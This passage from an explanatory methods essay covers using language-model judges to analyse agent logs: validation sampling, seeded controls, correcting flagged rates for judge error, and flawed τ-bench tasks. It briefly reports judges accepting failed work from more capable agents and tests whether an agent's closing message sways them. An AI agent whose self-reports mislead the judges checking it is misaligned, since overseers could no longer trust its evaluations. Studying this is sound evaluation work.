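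Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how common a label is in successes and failures before any other analysis. If a supposed failure mode is more common in successes, its definition may be faulty. Analysts who read only a sample also have to account for how they chose it. If they read all 50 failures but only 50 of the 150 successes, they have to count each success three times. Otherwise the agent will seem to fail half its tasks instead of a quarter.

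Software defaults can instead bias the sample toward successful attempts. If the user doesn't specify which attempts at a task to analyse, Transect selects the earliest successful one.

### Hide the outcome and set traces aside

Knowing the outcome can bias a judge, so where possible the analyst should remove scores, test results, final answers and the model's name from the judge's copy of the log. If the rest of the log reveals the outcome, the analyst should report that the judge could see it.

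People who label the validation traces shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the verdicts, which could have biased the human labels towards the judge's.

Researchers should not use the validation traces to develop the judge's prompt. Dubois and colleagues report that their judge assigned the correct refusal label, out of four, 99.0% of the time. After reviewing these results, they revised a definition and checked the new version against the same validation set. Agreement measured this way will tend to be too high because the revision was a response to the same traces.

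The validation set also has to include traces that the judge did not flag, and the analyst has to weight the flagged and unflagged samples by the number of traces each represents. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 traces. People check 50 flagged traces and find 40 with errors, then check 50 unflagged ones and find 5. At those rates, about 80 of the 100 flagged traces and 90 of the 900 unflagged traces contain errors, so the judge caught about 80 of 170, or 47%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 40 of 45, or 89%.

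### Add controls and repeat the judging

The study should include traces with seeded errors and intact traces, ideally with an intact version of each altered trace. *trajectory-judge* (2026) pairs faulty agent runs with clean runs of the same tasks. The judge's score is the share of pairs in which it flags only the faulty run minus the share in which it flags only the clean one, so a judge that flags every run scores zero.

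Controls can also test what a judge responds to. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) makes four altered versions of each of 720 solutions. Two versions damage the reasoning but keep the right answer, and one changes only the final answer. The fourth puts the same wrong number wherever the right answer appeared, so the reasoning seems to support that number. A program made all the edits to avoid giving the altered versions another language model's style.

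Rerunning the same judge measures only its stability. In the research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, five passes by one judge gave the same activity label for 81.7% of outputs. Using a different judge and a reworded prompt is a harder test. The analyst should decide beforehand which combination of judge and prompt is the main analysis, and report the results for every combination.

### Test causal claims by intervention

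A claim that a step or behaviour caused failures needs a replay or a randomised test on new tasks, however accurate the labels are.

The same applies to explanations of a judge's mistakes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) randomly showed or hid an agent's closing message to test the plausible idea that this message leads judges to accept failed work. The predicted effect did not appear with any of the three judges. Some effect may still exist in other settings, but without the experiment the explanation might have gone unchallenged.

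### A benchmark score that changed its meaning

Kirgis and colleagues used logs to examine the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On average, the 13 agents completed 20.8% of the tasks in all five attempts, which looks like evidence that agents are unreliable.

Some tasks, however, had success rates below 5%, and more capable agents failed relatively more often on some tasks. The researchers used these patterns to write a rubric. Two judges then read failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers checked every task by hand and found problems in 25 of the 50. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

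The two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, which made up half the benchmark. The original score showed how often agents matched the answer key, but it was a poor measure of how reliably they could serve customers.

The corrected score may be somewhat too high because the judges' rubric covered only failed runs, so the judges could not find tasks where the benchmark wrongly passed an agent. The hand check was also essential because both judges flagged tasks that the researchers considered sound. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 of the 25 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 sound ones.

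### Correct the rate for the judge's errors

If the analyst knows how often a judge errs, a standard formula can correct the share of traces it flags. Sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of intact traces that it leaves unflagged:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Mittal and Arike found that o4-mini flagged 94.2% of flawed solutions and 40.4% of intact ones, so its sensitivity is 0.942 and its specificity is 0.596. Suppose that it flags 50% of a new sample:

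true rate = (0.50 + 0.596 − 1) ÷ (0.942 + 0.596 − 1) = 0.096 ÷ 0.538 ≈ 0.18

An estimated 18% of the traces are flawed, much lower than the 50% that the judge flagged. The judge would flag 40.4% of the sample even if no trace were flawed, and 94.2% if all of them were. The observed 50% is about 18% of the way from 40.4% to 94.2%.

When a behaviour is rare, correcting for the judge's errors matters even if the judge is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to find pairs of similar review comments. At those rates, an observed frequency of 5% becomes about 2% after correction. The paper reports both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see the size of the correction.

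The corrected estimate is less certain than the raw one because the judge's error rates are also measured with uncertainty. With a sample of 1,000 traces, the raw estimate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes both sources of uncertainty. With 450 flawed and 450 intact controls, as in C²-Faith, the corrected estimate is 18% with a margin of about 9 points. With 100 of each, the margin is about 16 points, which gives a 95% interval of 2% to 34%.

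Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the traces are probably intact. Using 180 intact controls and 20 flawed ones would reduce the margin from 16 points to 13 without extra labels. The correction can be useless if there are very few controls. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that depended on it fell below zero.

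### When the error rates do not carry over

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates on flawed traces and on sound traces are the same for the new set as for the controls. The share of flawed traces can differ between the two sets, so half of the controls can be flawed. The assumption may not hold if the controls contain seeded errors. The table shows what the same 50% would mean if the judge's real error rates differed from the measured ones.

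| Flawed traces flagged | Intact traces flagged | True rate if 50% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 40.4% | 18% |
| 70% | 40.4% | 32% |
| 94.2% | 30% | 31% |
| 94.2% | 50% | 0% |

The margin of error reflects only the number of traces, so it does not account for these differences. Adding more seeded controls would narrow the interval, but the estimate could still be wrong.

A judge's detection rate can depend heavily on the kind of error. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, in engineering solutions without changing any digits. Four judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. A judge calibrated on arithmetic slips could therefore badly undercount conceptual mistakes. The best remedy is to have people label a random sample of the traces under study, measure the error rates there, and use planted errors as a separate check.

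Comparing models is even riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers.

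New versions of the same agent can cause this problem too. On coding tasks, Li found that judges wrongly accepted more failed work from more capable agents. Reusing judges' error rates measured on an older version raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A developer who wants to know whether an update reduced a fault should therefore label traces from both versions.

Fiedler recommends reporting whether a rate is raw or corrected, the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their uncertainty, the number of labelled traces, and whether these included traces from every model being compared. If sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1, the judge can hardly distinguish flawed traces from intact ones. In that case, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

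### Does judging the judge require another judge?

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that a judge needs evaluation as much as the agent does, which could lead to an endless chain of evaluators. They reply that finding a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently for thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a competent grader. This is plausible, but their own judges' false alarms on τ-bench show that an easier task doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

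Adding judges doesn't correct the mistakes they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 92 errors that one judge made on health questions with the verdicts of three other judges. The others gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

The regress ends when the analyst can compare the judge with something other than a judgement, such as a calculation, a record of what the experimenters changed or the result of a replay. How much this settles depends on the claim:

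| Claim | Check that needs no further judge | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 contains an arithmetic error | Multiply 14 by 12 | Whether the error mattered |
| The judge finds seeded errors | Compare its verdicts with the record of edits | Whether natural errors are as easy to find |
| The agent issued a refund | Look in the database | Whether an unclear policy allowed it |
| Correcting a step makes success more likely | Replay the run with and without the correction, scored by a program | Whether the program scores success correctly |
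| The agent formed few hypotheses | None | What counts as a hypothesis, and whether the judge noticed them all |

Programmatic checks can also be wrong. τ-bench graded agents automatically, but its answer key or grading was wrong in many tasks. People found these errors by reading the policy, the logs and the expected actions together, so a programmatic check may need human review before it can serve as a standard for judges.

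For claims like the one in the last row, the analyst has to rely on people who apply an agreed definition, and people disagree too. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 τ-bench tasks and reached different conclusions from Kirgis and colleagues on nine. More labellers could show how much the answer depends on who reads the logs, but some of the disagreement may be about what should count as a flawed task.
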